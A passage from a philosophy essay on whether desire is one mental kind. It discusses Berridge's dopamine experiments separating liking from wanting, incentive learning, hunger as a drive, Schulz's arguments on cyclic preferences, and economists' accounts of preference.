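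The researchers injected a poison that destroys dopamine neurons into 28 rats and a harmless solution into ten others. To find out whether liking survives when wanting has gone, they analysed only the twelve poisoned rats that did not start eating again in the 17 days after surgery. These twelve had lost on average 90 per cent of the dopamine in the neostriatum and 74 per cent in the nucleus accumbens, two of the neurons' target regions. Three of them had lost more than 99 per cent in both.

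The rats that would not eat showed as many pleasure reactions to sugar as the healthy rats, and both groups showed more when the solution was stronger. Eight rats that had lost over 98 per cent of the dopamine in the neostriatum averaged 5.9 such reactions, against 3.3 in the healthy group. An earlier experiment, *Taste reactivity analysis of 6-hydroxydopamine-induced aphagia* (1989), had also found reactions to taste essentially unchanged, but those rats had kept about 15 per cent of their dopamine, so critics could argue that this was enough for pleasure.

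Berridge and Robinson also tested whether the reactions were only brainstem reflexes, which survive even in rats whose forebrain no longer controls them. They gave the dopamine-depleted rats a new sweet drink three times, each time followed by an injection that made them ill. Afterwards the rats gaped at the drink they had enjoyed, much as the healthy rats did. Rats without a working forebrain do not change their facial reactions after such training. In a third experiment, the sedative diazepam increased the dopamine-depleted rats' pleasure reactions, as it does in other rats.

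Wanting can also increase when liking does not. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a brain region, makes rats eat eagerly, but Berridge and Elliot Valenstein found that it did not increase their pleasure reactions to food. If anything, the rats showed more disgust.

These results are strong evidence against Morillo's theory, since she identified desire with a pleasure that she took to be the release of dopamine. They also count against the simple pleasure theory. If wanting sugar were a disposition to enjoy it, the dopamine-depleted rats would still want it while they starved beside it. The results are less of a problem for Schroeder, who holds that the reward system normally causes pleasure but is not identical to it, so something else can cause pleasure when the reward system does not.

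He still has to explain how rats without dopamine could learn to dislike a drink if reward-based learning depends on dopamine. He could attribute this learning to the parallel punishment system. Berridge and Robinson doubt that the brain uses one system to learn decreases in value and another to learn increases, but they tested only decreases, so it remains open whether rats without dopamine can also learn increases.

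It is more natural to conclude from the experiments alone that pleasure and desire are different things that usually go together than that there are two kinds of desire. A rat can enjoy the sugar on its tongue without wanting more. Berridge points out that liking alone is an emotional state that may have no object and may not lead to any pursuit. Cases of wanting without liking support the same conclusion. According to Richard Holton and Berridge, addicts may crave a drug that they neither like nor see any good in, and this craving still seems to be a desire in the everyday sense.

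### A repulsive cue that becomes attractive

How much an animal wants a thing can also differ from what it has learned about that thing's value. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats to expect an extremely salty solution whenever a particular metal lever slid out of the wall with a particular sound. The solution was about three times as salty as seawater. Rats usually refuse to drink anything like it, so the researchers ran it straight into their mouths. A second lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar water, and a third signalled nothing. The rats did not have to press any of the levers. Over at least 50 pairings they learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the far wall.

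One night the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a state the rats had never been in. The next day they showed the rats the levers without giving them any salt. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They pushed it down over 1,000 per cent more than on any earlier day. Their behaviour toward the sugar lever did not change, and they still ignored the lever that signalled nothing, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. When their sodium returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the strong solution again.

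Learning by prediction error, in the simple form of the monkey example, cannot produce this. Every pairing with the horrible taste had lowered the lever's value, and the rats had not had a chance to learn that the taste had become pleasant. If they had learned only in this way, they would have avoided the lever until a few good experiences had raised its value again. Robinson and Berridge conclude that the brain works out how attractive a cue is when the animal meets it, by combining what the cue signals with the body's current state. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* gives a mathematical version of this idea.

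The salt experiment also matters for Pober's account of the reward system, in which signals from inside the body affect the calculation of received reward but not of expected reward. The experiment suggests that they must affect both. Pober could easily add this, but expected reward would then depend on the body's current needs as well as on a record of past experience.

The experiment separates wanting from the value that a cue has acquired through experience. It does not separate wanting from liking, because over 80 per cent of the rats also made pleasure reactions near the end of the lever's appearance, as if they were already tasting something good.

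Neuroscientists still dispute what the dopamine in these experiments signals, because most recordings of brain activity fit more than one hypothesis. Dopamine neurons that respond to a light before juice might signal an error in prediction, as Schultz's followers believe, or the new attractiveness of the light, as Berridge believes. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that when rats with normal sodium tasted salt, the activity of their dopamine neurons fell below its usual level. In sodium-depleted rats, the same taste produced peaks even larger than those for sugar. This fits Berridge's view, but also the prediction-error view, since salt is more rewarding to a depleted rat. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed another hypothesis in 2022, that dopamine release conveys information about what causes what.

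Schroeder identifies the reward system with a particular dopamine circuit, so his theory would be seriously weakened if that circuit turned out to do something else. Pober leaves open which parts of the brain do the calculating. His version would survive as long as some system predicts rewards and learns from errors, but it would no longer rest on any particular finding about dopamine.

### Goals, habits and tasting again

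The rats in the salt study did not have to do anything to get the salt. When a rat presses a lever *for* food, further processes come in. In the early 1980s Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson developed a way of telling them apart, now known as *outcome devaluation*. The lecture slides *Preference vs Aversion* describe the usual procedure:

1. A rat learns to press a lever that delivers sugar, a food it has not met before.
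2. In a different chamber, the experimenter makes the rat ill after it has eaten sugar, and then lets it taste sugar again.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing.

If the rat presses less than rats that are not averse to sugar, it must be combining its knowledge that the lever brings sugar with the low value that sugar now has. The lever delivers nothing during the test so that the rat cannot learn then that pressing leads to something nasty. Such pressing is under *goal-directed control*, meaning it depends on knowledge of what the action brings about and on the current value of that outcome. To check that illness does not simply put rats off pressing, experimenters can give them two foods, one for pressing and one free, and devalue one or the other. The rats' pressing drops more when the devalued food is the one they were working for.

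A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer values acts from *habit*. The lever and the chamber trigger the movement because pressing there brought food in the past. Berridge and Robinson, citing Dickinson, note that very long training can make a response automatic in this way. They raise this as a worry about some recordings of dopamine neurons from monkeys that had performed the same response 10,000 times or more.

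Bernard Balleine and Dickinson then asked which part of the devaluation procedure reduces pressing. In a 1991 experiment, they made some rats ill right after the rats had eaten sugar, which made them averse to it, and others only after a delay, which did not. Before the test, they let half of each group taste sugar again and gave the other half water. Rats that were averse to sugar but had not tasted it since becoming ill did not press less, even though they would have found the sugar disgusting. Only the averse rats that had tasted it again pressed less.

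Dickinson and Balleine call this *incentive learning* and argue that it also applies to hunger. In their view, an animal has to eat a food while hungry to learn what it is worth in that state, because hunger does not directly set the food's value. A rat that learned to press a lever for a food when well fed will not work harder for it when hungry until it has eaten that food while hungry.

This may be compatible with the salt experiment, even though a new bodily need changed the rats' behaviour at once there. Those rats were attracted to a cue, whereas Dickinson and Balleine are concerned with work for a goal. A change in the body may affect the attraction of cues directly but the value of goals only through experience. If so, a rat could be attracted to a sign of a food before it is willing to work for that food.

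The distinction may be less sharp. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes salt-depleted rats as responding more for salt even without a chance to relearn its value. If this holds for pressing a lever to get salt, and not only for approaching a lever that signals it, then salt is an exception to the rule that bodily needs require incentive learning.

### Whether hunger is a desire

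In *Why Hunger is not a Desire*, Butlin (2017) uses incentive learning to argue that hunger is a drive and not a desire, because drives and desires influence action in different ways. A desire for sugar makes a rat press a lever when it knows that the lever brings sugar. Hunger works more indirectly, by changing how rewarding various things are to the rat, and the rat's desires change as it experiences those rewards. Butlin considers this sharp distinction between drives and desires an advantage over Schroeder's theory.

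Schroeder treats hunger as a brief desire that derives from a lasting one, the desire to keep the body's energy in balance, which he attributes to the hypothalamus. Matthen, in *Hunger, homeostasis, and desire*, objects that on this view eating would not itself be a reward, because the reward would come only once the body was back in balance. Yet food and sweets clearly reward rats and people well before their blood sugar recovers.

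Matthen thinks instead that hunger is a desire in its own right, a *sensory* one. An internal sense produces it through hormones, without reasoning, much as the eyes produce visual experiences. It is still a desire because being hungry gives someone a reason to eat without any further motive. Suppose it is one o'clock and a man has had only coffee since seven. If he notices his hunger, he normally eats. If he is absorbed in a difficult article, he may not notice it, and it has no effect. If he has to be at a doctoral examination, he feels hungry but puts off lunch without much trouble. According to Matthen, a compulsion or a habit would not depend on his awareness in this way. Hunger also affects what people learn. Someone who is hungry in a strange city and finds delicious food down a side street is more likely to take that street the next time he is hungry there.

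Matthen relies mostly on cases of eating when food is available, whereas Butlin relies on incentive learning, which concerns work for a particular food that is out of reach. A hungry rat will eat food in front of it, so hunger could be a desire to eat, and the rat might only have to learn that these pellets would satisfy that desire. But the rat has eaten the pellets before and knows how to get them. If hunger combined with that knowledge as desires are supposed to combine with beliefs, the rat should press harder at once. Butlin can explain why it doesn't, while Matthen has to suppose that the rat doesn't know one very specific fact, that pellets are good when one is hungry.

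This supports Butlin's view in the case of rats, but people are harder to judge. A man who has never been hungry at sea can work out that he will want the sandwiches in the locker without tasting one first. His hunger may therefore combine with what he knows in a way that a rat's does not.

### From separate mechanisms to separate kinds

Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge (2009), in *Dissecting components of reward*, describe liking, wanting and learning as components of reward that can come apart. Together with the work on goals and drives, this suggests an argument that desire is not one kind:

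1. The attraction of cues, the value an animal puts on its goals, and drives such as hunger are all things that people call desires.
2. Experimenters can change one of these and leave another as it was, so they depend on different mechanisms.
3. States that depend on different mechanisms do not form one mental kind.
4. Therefore, the states that people call desires do not form one mental kind.

The first premise leaves out habits and liking because neither is a good example of a desire. A rat that presses out of habit is not pursuing anything, and liking can occur without pursuit. Butlin would still reject the premise, or at least its importance. If hunger only seems to be a desire, then the difference between hunger and a desire for sugar doesn't show that there are two kinds of desire, just as the difference between whales and fish doesn't show that there are two kinds of fish.

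Showing that one process can be disrupted without the other is not enough to establish the second premise. A mechanic can disable a car's brakes without affecting its engine, but both are parts of one machine. If the attraction of cues and the value of goals were parts of a single system that produces desires only when both are working, it would be a mistake to call each part a kind of desire. Berridge's remark that liking and wanting are both necessary for reward in the full sense gives this view some support. But experiments in which one process produces pursuit without the other are evidence against it. The salt-depleted rats approached the lever although they had never learned to get anything by doing so. A rat that has become averse to sugar but has not tasted it again still works for sugar, although its body would reject it. Different processes explain the pursuit in these two cases.

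Defenders of a kind defined by causal role deny the third premise. They can accept all the experiments and say that different mechanisms do the same job of making animals go after things. But the experiments are mostly about behaviour, and they show differences in the job as well as in the mechanisms. When a rat's body begins to lack salt, a cue for salt can attract it immediately. When its hunger changes, it may keep working for food at the old rate until it has eaten the food in its new state. Someone who knew only that the rat "wants" something could not predict which of these would happen.

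A defender of the single role can describe it in more general terms, so that these differences don't matter. She might say that a desire is any state that tends to make an animal get what the state is for. All three states then qualify, and the description still supports some predictions, such as that a hungry rat, a rat that values sugar and a rat attracted to a lever will all be hard to keep away from something. But a more general description supports fewer predictions, and this one may also count habits that reliably lead to food as desires.

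Alternatively, she can choose Pober's more specific role for desire, which is to motivate intentional action. On that evidence alone, the salt-depleted rats don't seem to have had a desire in this sense. Nibbling a metal lever doesn't produce salt, and nothing they had learned suggested that it would. The value a rat puts on sugar fits the role much better, because it combines with the rat's knowledge of what the lever does. A theory limited to states of this sort has a good chance of describing one kind of mental state. But it would exclude hunger, at least in rats, and perhaps the craving a smoker feels at the sight of a cigarette after he has decided to quit, which most people would readily call a desire.

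## Wanting one thing and preferring one thing to another

A desire has one object and a preference has at least two, so wanting is a *one-place* attitude and preferring is a *two-place* one. "Nora wants tea" is complete, but "Nora prefers tea" leaves out what she prefers it to.

Preferring is not simply a kind of wanting, nor wanting a kind of preferring. A man who has to have either flu or a broken leg prefers flu, but he wants neither. Nora may want to learn Italian and to repaint her kitchen without ever having compared the two. One could reply that the man prefers flu because he is more averse to the broken leg, and that the strengths of Nora's desires already settle which she would choose. But someone who says this still treats preferring as different from wanting, and adds only that preferences derive from desires.

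Wanting might also be derived from preferring, so that to want tea is just to prefer having it to not having it. But Nora might go without tea by having coffee, by having nothing, or by having an accident on the way to the shop, and how much she prefers tea depends on which of these she compares it with. Jeffrey's version of decision theory averages over these alternatives, weighted by how probable she thinks each one is, so the strength of her desire depends partly on her beliefs.

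Schulz asks whether desires or preferences are basic, meaning which the mind starts from when it works out the other. He argues that neither rational choice theory nor the limits of memory can settle this, but that some observed patterns of choice favour the view that preferences are basic.

### Two ways to calculate the same ranking

Rational choice theory seems to offer an argument to each side. It gives each outcome its own utility, which looks like the strength of a desire. But representation theorems derive those utilities from preferences. To show that the theory fits both views, one can define a *primary preference* as a difference between utilities:

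PP(A, B) = u(A) − u(B)

Suppose tea has a utility of 10 for Nora, coffee 7 and cocoa 0, and she is choosing between two cafés. The Corner Café serves tea if its kettle works, which has a probability of 0.6, and otherwise cocoa. The Station Café serves only coffee. If she starts from desires, the Corner Café has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 and the Station Café 7, so the Corner Café is worse by 1. If she starts from primary preferences, she compares what the two cafés would serve her in each case. Tea is better than coffee by 3 and cocoa is worse by 7, so the weighted total is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−7) = −1, and the Corner Café is again worse by 1. The two methods always agree, because the difference between two weighted sums equals the weighted sum of the differences.

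Although the definition of PP mentions u, desires need not be basic. One can instead start from the primary preferences, set some outcome at zero, and define the utility of every other outcome as its advantage over that one. This works as long as the advantages add up, so that PP(A, B) + PP(B, C) = PP(A, C). Differences between strengths of desire always meet this condition, but the idea of a comparison alone doesn't guarantee it.

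Nora's primary preference for tea over coffee compares outcomes, whereas her preference for the Station Café compares acts and already includes her belief about the kettle. Only the primary preference could be the conative state that combines with belief to produce action. It is also narrower than a preference in the philosopher Daniel Hausman's sense, which is a ranking that takes everything relevant into account.

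### Too many preferences to store

John Pollock argues in *Evaluative Cognition* that preferences cannot be basic because no brain could hold enough of them. Suppose that 60 simple outcomes matter to an agent, such as being warm or having tea. She must also evaluate their combinations, of which there are 2⁶⁰, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. Pollock cites Landauer's estimate that the brain stores around 10⁹ bits. A complete ranking would therefore have about a billion times as many entries as the brain has bits, even if it left out every detail that made no difference to her.

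That count is too high, which helps Pollock's argument. In his set-up, simple outcomes are the possible values of two-valued features of the world, so if the 60 outcomes belong to 30 features, many of the combinations contradict themselves. Each feature can take one value, take the other or go unmentioned, which leaves 3 to the power of 30 combinations, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, and that is still far too many.

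An agent who stores a number for each simple outcome has a much easier task. She keeps 60 numbers, adds them up when she needs to, and records the exceptions, which are combinations whose value differs from the sum. Pollock's example is a dish of vanilla ice cream, which is worth less to someone who has to eat a dill pickle first. He argues that an agent can't do the same with a ranking, because it is only ordinal and adding up positions in it makes no sense. In *Thinking about Acting*, he concludes that it is "computationally impossible" to base values on preferences.

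Schulz replies that graded preferences add up just as desires do. Let A, B, C and D have utilities of 10, 9, 8 and 1. An agent with desires values A and D together at 11 and B and C together at 17, a difference of −6. An agent with primary preferences can compare A with B (+1) and D with C (−7), and gets the same −6 without storing any combinations. Storing every pair of 60 simple outcomes would take 1,770 numbers instead of 60, but that is trivial for a brain.

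Pollock's argument therefore shows that the mind needs strengths, but not that the strengths must belong to single things. His view still has a small advantage when one combination contains more things than the other. To compare tea and cake with coffee alone, the second agent has to compare cake with no cake, and a graded preference for cake over no cake is very close to a desire for cake.

### The argument from cycles

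Schulz's own argument for preferences starts from people who choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

1. If the strengths of a person's desires fix how she evaluates things, her evaluations are transitive, because no three numbers can each be greater than the next in a circle.
2. People sometimes choose in cycles.
3. Basic preferences can form a cycle, since someone might prefer A to B by 1, B to C by 1, and C to A by 2.
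4. Therefore, basic preferences make it easier to explain how people choose.

The conclusion is only about which explanation is easier, so a desire-based account with something added could still be right. *Desires and Preferences* (2007), a blog post, makes the opening premise stronger by arguing that if preferences only reported the strengths of desires, cyclic preferences would be "not just irrational, but strictly impossible". One commenter answered that a person might infer her preferences wrongly from her desires. Similarly, someone can believe that Alan is taller than Bill, Bill taller than Clare and Clare taller than Alan, although no three heights make this true. But if the commenter is right, people sometimes choose what they want less, and a defender of the desire-based account has to explain that mistake.

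A common objection to cyclic preferences is the money pump. Someone with cyclic preferences seems open to endless exploitation, like the man who paid ten pence to get back the cocoa he started with. Schulz considers this irrelevant because he is asking how people's minds work, not how they ought to work. At most, a money pump shows that cyclic preferences are costly or irrational, but *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) denies that they are always irrational.

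A money pump works only if someone offers the right trades in the right order to a victim who doesn't notice, so a defender of the objection can't simply assume that evolution would have removed minds with cyclic preferences. Someone who does notice can refuse the last trade, and her final ranking of acts will then be sensible even if her basic preferences still form a cycle. Schulz also cites work by Houston and colleagues on how animals that maximise their fitness can violate transitivity.

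### Cycles that are not really there

A more serious difficulty is that people's choices can look cyclic when their preferences are not. Suppose Nora is a guest at a friend's house. If she is offered a large or a small slice of cake, she takes the small one, because taking the large one would be greedy. If she is offered the small slice or a biscuit, she takes the biscuit. If she is offered the biscuit or the large slice, she takes the large slice. This looks like a cycle, but "the large slice when there was a smaller one" and "the large slice when there was only a biscuit" are different outcomes, and she can want one much more than the other.

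Broome's answer to Temkin's car example works the same way. But if we may redescribe the options whenever a cycle appears, no choice can count against transitivity. So the redescription has to mention something the person cares about for independent reasons, as Nora cares about whether she is being greedy.

A person may also change her mind between choices. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) describe someone who at each choice has one of three rankings, with equal probability: x above y above z, y above z above x, or z above x above y. x is above y in two of the three rankings, as is y above z, and z above x. Over many choices she will therefore pick x over y, y over z and z over x about two thirds of the time each, although none of her rankings is cyclic.

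Some researchers check for this by adding up the three frequencies. A transitive ranking can agree with at most two of the three choices in a cycle, so nobody who only switches between transitive rankings can have a total above 2. But mistakes can also push the total above 2. Suppose a person always prefers x to y, y to z and x to z, but errs 5 per cent of the time on each of the first two pairs and chooses z over x 25 per cent of the time. Her total is 0.95 + 0.95 + 0.25 = 2.15.

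Such possibilities undermined much of the older evidence, including a 1991 experiment by Loomes, Starmer and Sugden that Schulz cites. According to *Risky decision making*, neither this experiment nor Amos Tversky's well-known 1969 study was decisive, because transitive models could also explain the data.

### Evidence from fast choices

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to try to separate real preference cycles from noise. People choose more slowly and make more mistakes when they are close to indifferent. If the cycles were due to mistakes, at least some of the choices in each cycle should be slow.

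The method reveals a preference for x over y only if, for every time limit, the person chose x at least as often as y within that limit. A majority for x that depends on slow choices doesn't meet this condition. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if the true choice frequencies and response times meet it for every pair in a cycle, no model with transitive preferences can explain them. The proof allows any noise that averages to zero, as long as stronger preferences produce faster choices.

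They applied the method to two existing experiments. In one, by Kalenscher and colleagues (2010), which Schulz also cites, 30 people chose between five lotteries while lying in a brain scanner. The lotteries ran from a 29 per cent chance of $500 to a 41 per cent chance of $400, and each person faced each pair 20 times. One participant, number 27, usually chose

- a 41 per cent chance of $400 over a 38 per cent chance of $425 (65 per cent of the time),
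- a 38 per cent chance of $425 over a 35 per cent chance of $450 (90 per cent), and
- a 35 per cent chance of $450 over a 41 per cent chance of $400 (60 per cent).

All three choices passed the test. Another participant had a similar cycle, but one of its three choices failed, so that case was inconclusive. The typical real cycle had the same form as participant 27's. People repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up a large part of that chance to get the money back.

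Where the method revealed a preference for every pair in a possible cycle, the preferences were cyclic in 13.8 per cent of cases on average. In the other experiment, in which Davis-Stober and colleagues (2015) had 60 people make 960 choices each, the figure was 19.2 per cent. Individuals differed a great deal. In the brain-scanner experiment, some had no revealed cycles and others had them in up to half of the cases.

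The working paper had not been peer reviewed, and it overstates this evidence by calling it "conclusive". The proof concerns a person's true choice frequencies and response times, but the brain-scanner experiment estimates them from 20 choices per pair. Participant 27 chose the 35 per cent chance of $450 over the 41 per cent chance of $400 in only 12 of 20 trials, and someone tossing a coin would choose it at least that often about a quarter of the time. Some of the revealed cycles may therefore be due to chance. The researchers also ran both experiments to study violations of transitivity, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often people choose in cycles in everyday life.

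Other experiments use lotteries designed to produce cycles. Suppose that three lotteries each have three equally likely prizes:

| Lottery | Prizes |
|---|---|
| Red | $2, $4 or $9 |
| Green | $1, $6 or $8 |
| Blue | $3, $5 or $7 |

Suppose three lotteries, Red, Green and Blue, each have three equally likely prizes. When one prize is drawn from each of two lotteries, Red pays more than Green in five of the nine possible combinations, Green pays more than Blue in five, and Blue pays more than Red in five. Someone who always chooses the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose in a cycle. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries like these and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice.

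Birnbaum (2021) repeated the design with 22 people who faced each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. His analysis assumes that a person's preferences may change between sessions but not within one, so if someone answers the same question differently within a session, at least one answer must be a mistake. Most participants made choices consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time. So real cycles probably exist, though in a minority of people and with lotteries chosen to bring them out.

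### Cycles among acts and cycles among outcomes

These experiments support Schulz less than they seem to, because choosing a lottery is an act whose outcome depends on chance. Someone who chooses in a cycle between Red, Green and Blue may always want $9 more than $8 and $8 more than $7. Her preferences among outcomes are then transitive, and the cycle comes from the rule she uses to combine them with probabilities. The same may be true of participant 27, who presumably never preferred less money to more. Schulz needs a cycle among basic preferences, but this one is in the final ranking of acts.

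Graded desires can produce such a cycle even when the person takes their exact strengths into account. Suppose three acts have the following utilities, depending on which of three equally likely things happens:

| Act | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each act has an expected utility of 2. X is worse than Y by 1 in rain and in cloud, but better by 2 in sun. If the person gives a difference of 2 more than twice the weight of a difference of 1, perhaps because she dreads large regrets, she will choose X over Y. For the same reason she will choose Y over Z and Z over X. Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed in 1982, explains cycles in roughly this way. The opening premise of Schulz's argument therefore needs the further assumption that a person evaluates each act without regard to the alternative. Cycles can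 also arise when a person combines the rankings produced by several processes, even if each ranking is consistent.

A defender of desire could extend this explanation to outcomes that involve no chance. Perhaps Nora reassesses how much she wants a car each time she compares it with another, noticing its speed in one comparison and its safety in the next. Schulz could answer that a desire whose strength depends on the alternative is effectively a preference. This is partly right, but evaluating two options separately still differs from only comparing them.

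One test for separate evaluations is to ask people to value each option by itself and see whether the values match their choices. Noise complicates this test as well. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) shows that, on basic assumptions about noise, a person with stable preferences who usually chooses the safer of two options should also usually value it more highly. Some experimental results are inconsistent with stable preferences. Others look largely consistent with them when the analysis uses only an estimate of the population's average preference, but often inconsistent when it also uses each person's stated valuation. A mismatch would not show that comparisons are basic, since people might use one process to value things and another to choose between them.

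Cyclic preferences would also weaken Schulz's answer to Pollock. In the example with A, B, C and D, the agent could instead have matched A with C and D with B. The total would still be −6, because A beats C by 2 and D loses to B by 8. But if her preferences formed a cycle, so that A still beat B by 1 but lost to C by 2, matching A with B and D with C would still give −6, while matching A with C and D with B would give −10. In other cases the two ways of matching could favour different combinations, and she would need a further rule to choose between them. If cycles are rare, she could store them as exceptions, much as Pollock's agent stores the effect of the pickle on the ice cream. But a mind that stored desires could record the same exceptions, so the hypothesis that we store desires would explain the cycles just as well.

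## What economists mean by preference

A parent who goes to a dull school meeting out of duty might say that she would have preferred to stay at home, but an economist would usually say that she preferred to go. In everyday speech, a preference is one of several influences on choice, and duty can outweigh it, whereas in economics her sense of duty is part of her preference. Philosophers disagree about what sort of thing this wider preference is, and so about whether it is the same kind of state as a desire.

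### A ranking that covers everything

Daniel Hausman argued in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) that preferences in economics are "total subjective comparative evaluations". He uses "evaluation" for any ranking that influences choice. A preference is comparative because it ranks options against each other, and subjective because it ranks them as the person understands them, given her beliefs. It is total because, apart from her beliefs and the constraints on what she can do, everything that influences her choices does so through this ranking.

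Economists seldom define preference this way. Hausman draws the definition from five axioms. Two of them, completeness and transitivity, are the familiar conditions of decision theory. He thinks that economists also rely on three others, usually without stating them:

- *Context independence*: whether someone prefers A to B does not vary with the situation or with what else is available.
- *Stability*: her preferences stay much the same over the period that the economist is studying.
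- *Choice determination*: she never chooses an option if she knows of an available one that she prefers, and if she knows of an available option that she prefers to all the others, she chooses it.

Hausman claims that preferences must be the sort of thing that *could* satisfy the axioms. The axioms do not define preference, since someone with incomplete preferences still has preferences.

Most of what economists mean by preference follows from the assumption that preferences determine choice. If Jill's preferences determine what she chooses, given her beliefs and constraints, they must be able to move her to act. They must also take into account everything she considers relevant. If they left out her moral commitments, she would sometimes think the option she preferred was wrong and reject it, so her preferences would not determine her choice. Completeness and transitivity imply that preferences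 are comparative.

If preferences must be independent of context, the options have to be described completely. Jack may like two scoops of ice cream better than one, but not after a large dinner or when the second scoop is likely to drip on his suit. He therefore has no context-independent preference between one scoop and two. Strictly, he would have to rank complete states of the world that differ only in how many scoops he eats.

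Nobody has a complete and consistent ranking of such things. Forming one would require settling the conflicts between a vast number of considerations, so Hausman treats the axioms as idealisations. They may be close enough to the truth in a limited setting, such as a customer's choice between the few cars she can afford. He also holds that a total ranking need not be careful and can even be based on a whim. Jill's ranking of options by how much she would enjoy them is only partial, however long she has thought about it, unless enjoyment is all that matters to her.

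On this account a preference is a mental state, but most of the desires discussed so far are not preferences. The parent's wish to stay at home, or a smoker's craving for a cigarette, is one consideration in a total ranking. The closest match to preference among the theories of desire is Heathwood's behavioural sense of "desire", in which a person most wants whatever she would choose.

### States identified by what they do

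Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, also hold that preferences are real mental states, but they identify them by their role, which is to motivate action. Franz leaves his office for a café because he prefers to drink coffee and believes that the café has coffee and the office doesn't. Their argument is as follows:

1. The best theories of economic decisions include something that plays the role of preference.
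2. In any normal science, if the best theories could not be true unless a certain thing existed, scientists should provisionally accept that it exists, unless they have independent reasons to doubt the theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.
4. Therefore, economists should provisionally accept that preferences exist.

Dietrich and List compare preferences to the Higgs boson, which physicists posited long before anyone detected it. But a theory can also include things that are not components of anything. In mechanics, a ring has a centre of mass, although there is only air at that point. The success of economics might similarly show that people have preferences without showing that each preference is a separate part of the mind. Dietrich and List partly allow for this, since they accept that economic models may simplify mental states and capture only their structure.

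If they are right, economic preference plays the role that people ordinarily ascribe to desire. The two would then be the same kind of state, at least if sharing a role is enough to make them so.

Guala (2019), in *Preferences*, agrees that preferences are defined by what they do but denies that they are always mental. He calls them *belief-dependent dispositions*, meaning tendencies to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs. We can know what a person prefers without knowing what produces the preference, just as we can know that a vase is fragile without knowing how it breaks. Guala's example is Tony, who once felt sick after eating pepperoni pizza. The next time he could have had one, a gut feeling put him off. The time after that, he remembered being ill and decided against it. By the third time, he avoided it out of habit, without thinking. An economist can truly say that on all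 three occasions Tony preferred not to eat pepperoni pizza.

Economists and biologists also apply the theory of choice to things other than individual people. Guala gives the example of hermit crabs, which are more reluctant to leave a good shell than a poor one when they receive electric shocks. He also describes a family in which Vince prefers the mountains and Margie prefers the sea, so they spend half of each holiday in each place. The family's preference for a mixture does not reflect what either of them prefers. Guala doubts that any single science of the mind could explain the preferences of people, crabs, families and robots. One could still call all of these preferences mental because they play the right role, but he thinks this would be largely irrelevant to how economists work.

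Guala's account makes preference much wider than desire. Tony's habit counts as a preference, although habits are not good examples of desires. But a cocaine habit that did not respond at all to the price of cocaine would fall outside the theory of choice. On this account, behaviour has to respond to costs and benefits, but it doesn't matter what produces the response. Preference would then be a kind defined by causal role, but not a *mental* kind, and desires would be only one of the things that can fill the role.

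Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, denies that economists need an explicit definition of preference like Hausman's, though he thinks Hausman has produced a useful model of the theory. He points out that the economists who shaped the theory after the Second World War refused to explain where preferences come from or how they relate to anything subjective. On this view, economists do not have to say whether preferences are desires, judgments or habits, as long as preferences meet the theory's formal conditions.

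Angner also read Hausman as saying that people form preferences by a long process of weighing and combining partial evaluations. Hausman replied that he had no such theory, because people cannot form complete and transitive rankings of everything, but he admitted that some of his wording had encouraged the misreading. He still maintained that the post-war economists misdescribed their own practice. But he says that economists' mistaken statements about preference have had little effect on how they do economics, which somewhat supports Angner's claim that they can manage without a definition.

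### Preferences as patterns in choices

According to revealed preference theory, "Nora prefers tea to coffee" means only that she does or would choose tea when she can have either. The theory is about what "preference" means in economics, so an economist who accepts it can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her own mind. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, distinguishes the theory from two other things with the same name: a research programme that derives utility functions from data on choices, and the claim that economists should use no evidence except choices. As Dietrich and List point out, one can accept that restriction on evidence and still think that choices reveal something mental.

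Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that preferences are patterns in choices. People choose from impulse, habit, obligation or calculation, and an observer often can't tell which. An economist who treats preferences as patterns can apply one theory to all these choices, and to those of rats and pigeons too. Beck answers that Dietrich and List can also apply one theory to all of them, since many different processes can play one role. This advantage doesn't favour Thoma's view over theirs.

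Most philosophers of economics have rejected the pattern view because of two arguments. One is the *argument from belief*, which starts from cases in which someone is mistaken about their options. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado cream. If his choice were his preference, he would prefer eating wasabi to leaving it, and anyone who relied on this to predict his next meal would probably be wrong. In a case from Guala, Vincent and Tony both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but thinks it is closed. An economist therefore has to know what people believe before inferring their preferences from their choices, which would be unnecessary if preferences and choices were identical.

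Beck reports that Thoma's answer is to describe the options as the person sees them. Sam chose what he took to be avocado, and Tony chose from a set that did not include Pizza Vesuvio. The description should include any feature whose perceived presence or absence would change the person's choice. Describing options this way refers to the person's beliefs but, Thoma thinks, not to their motives.

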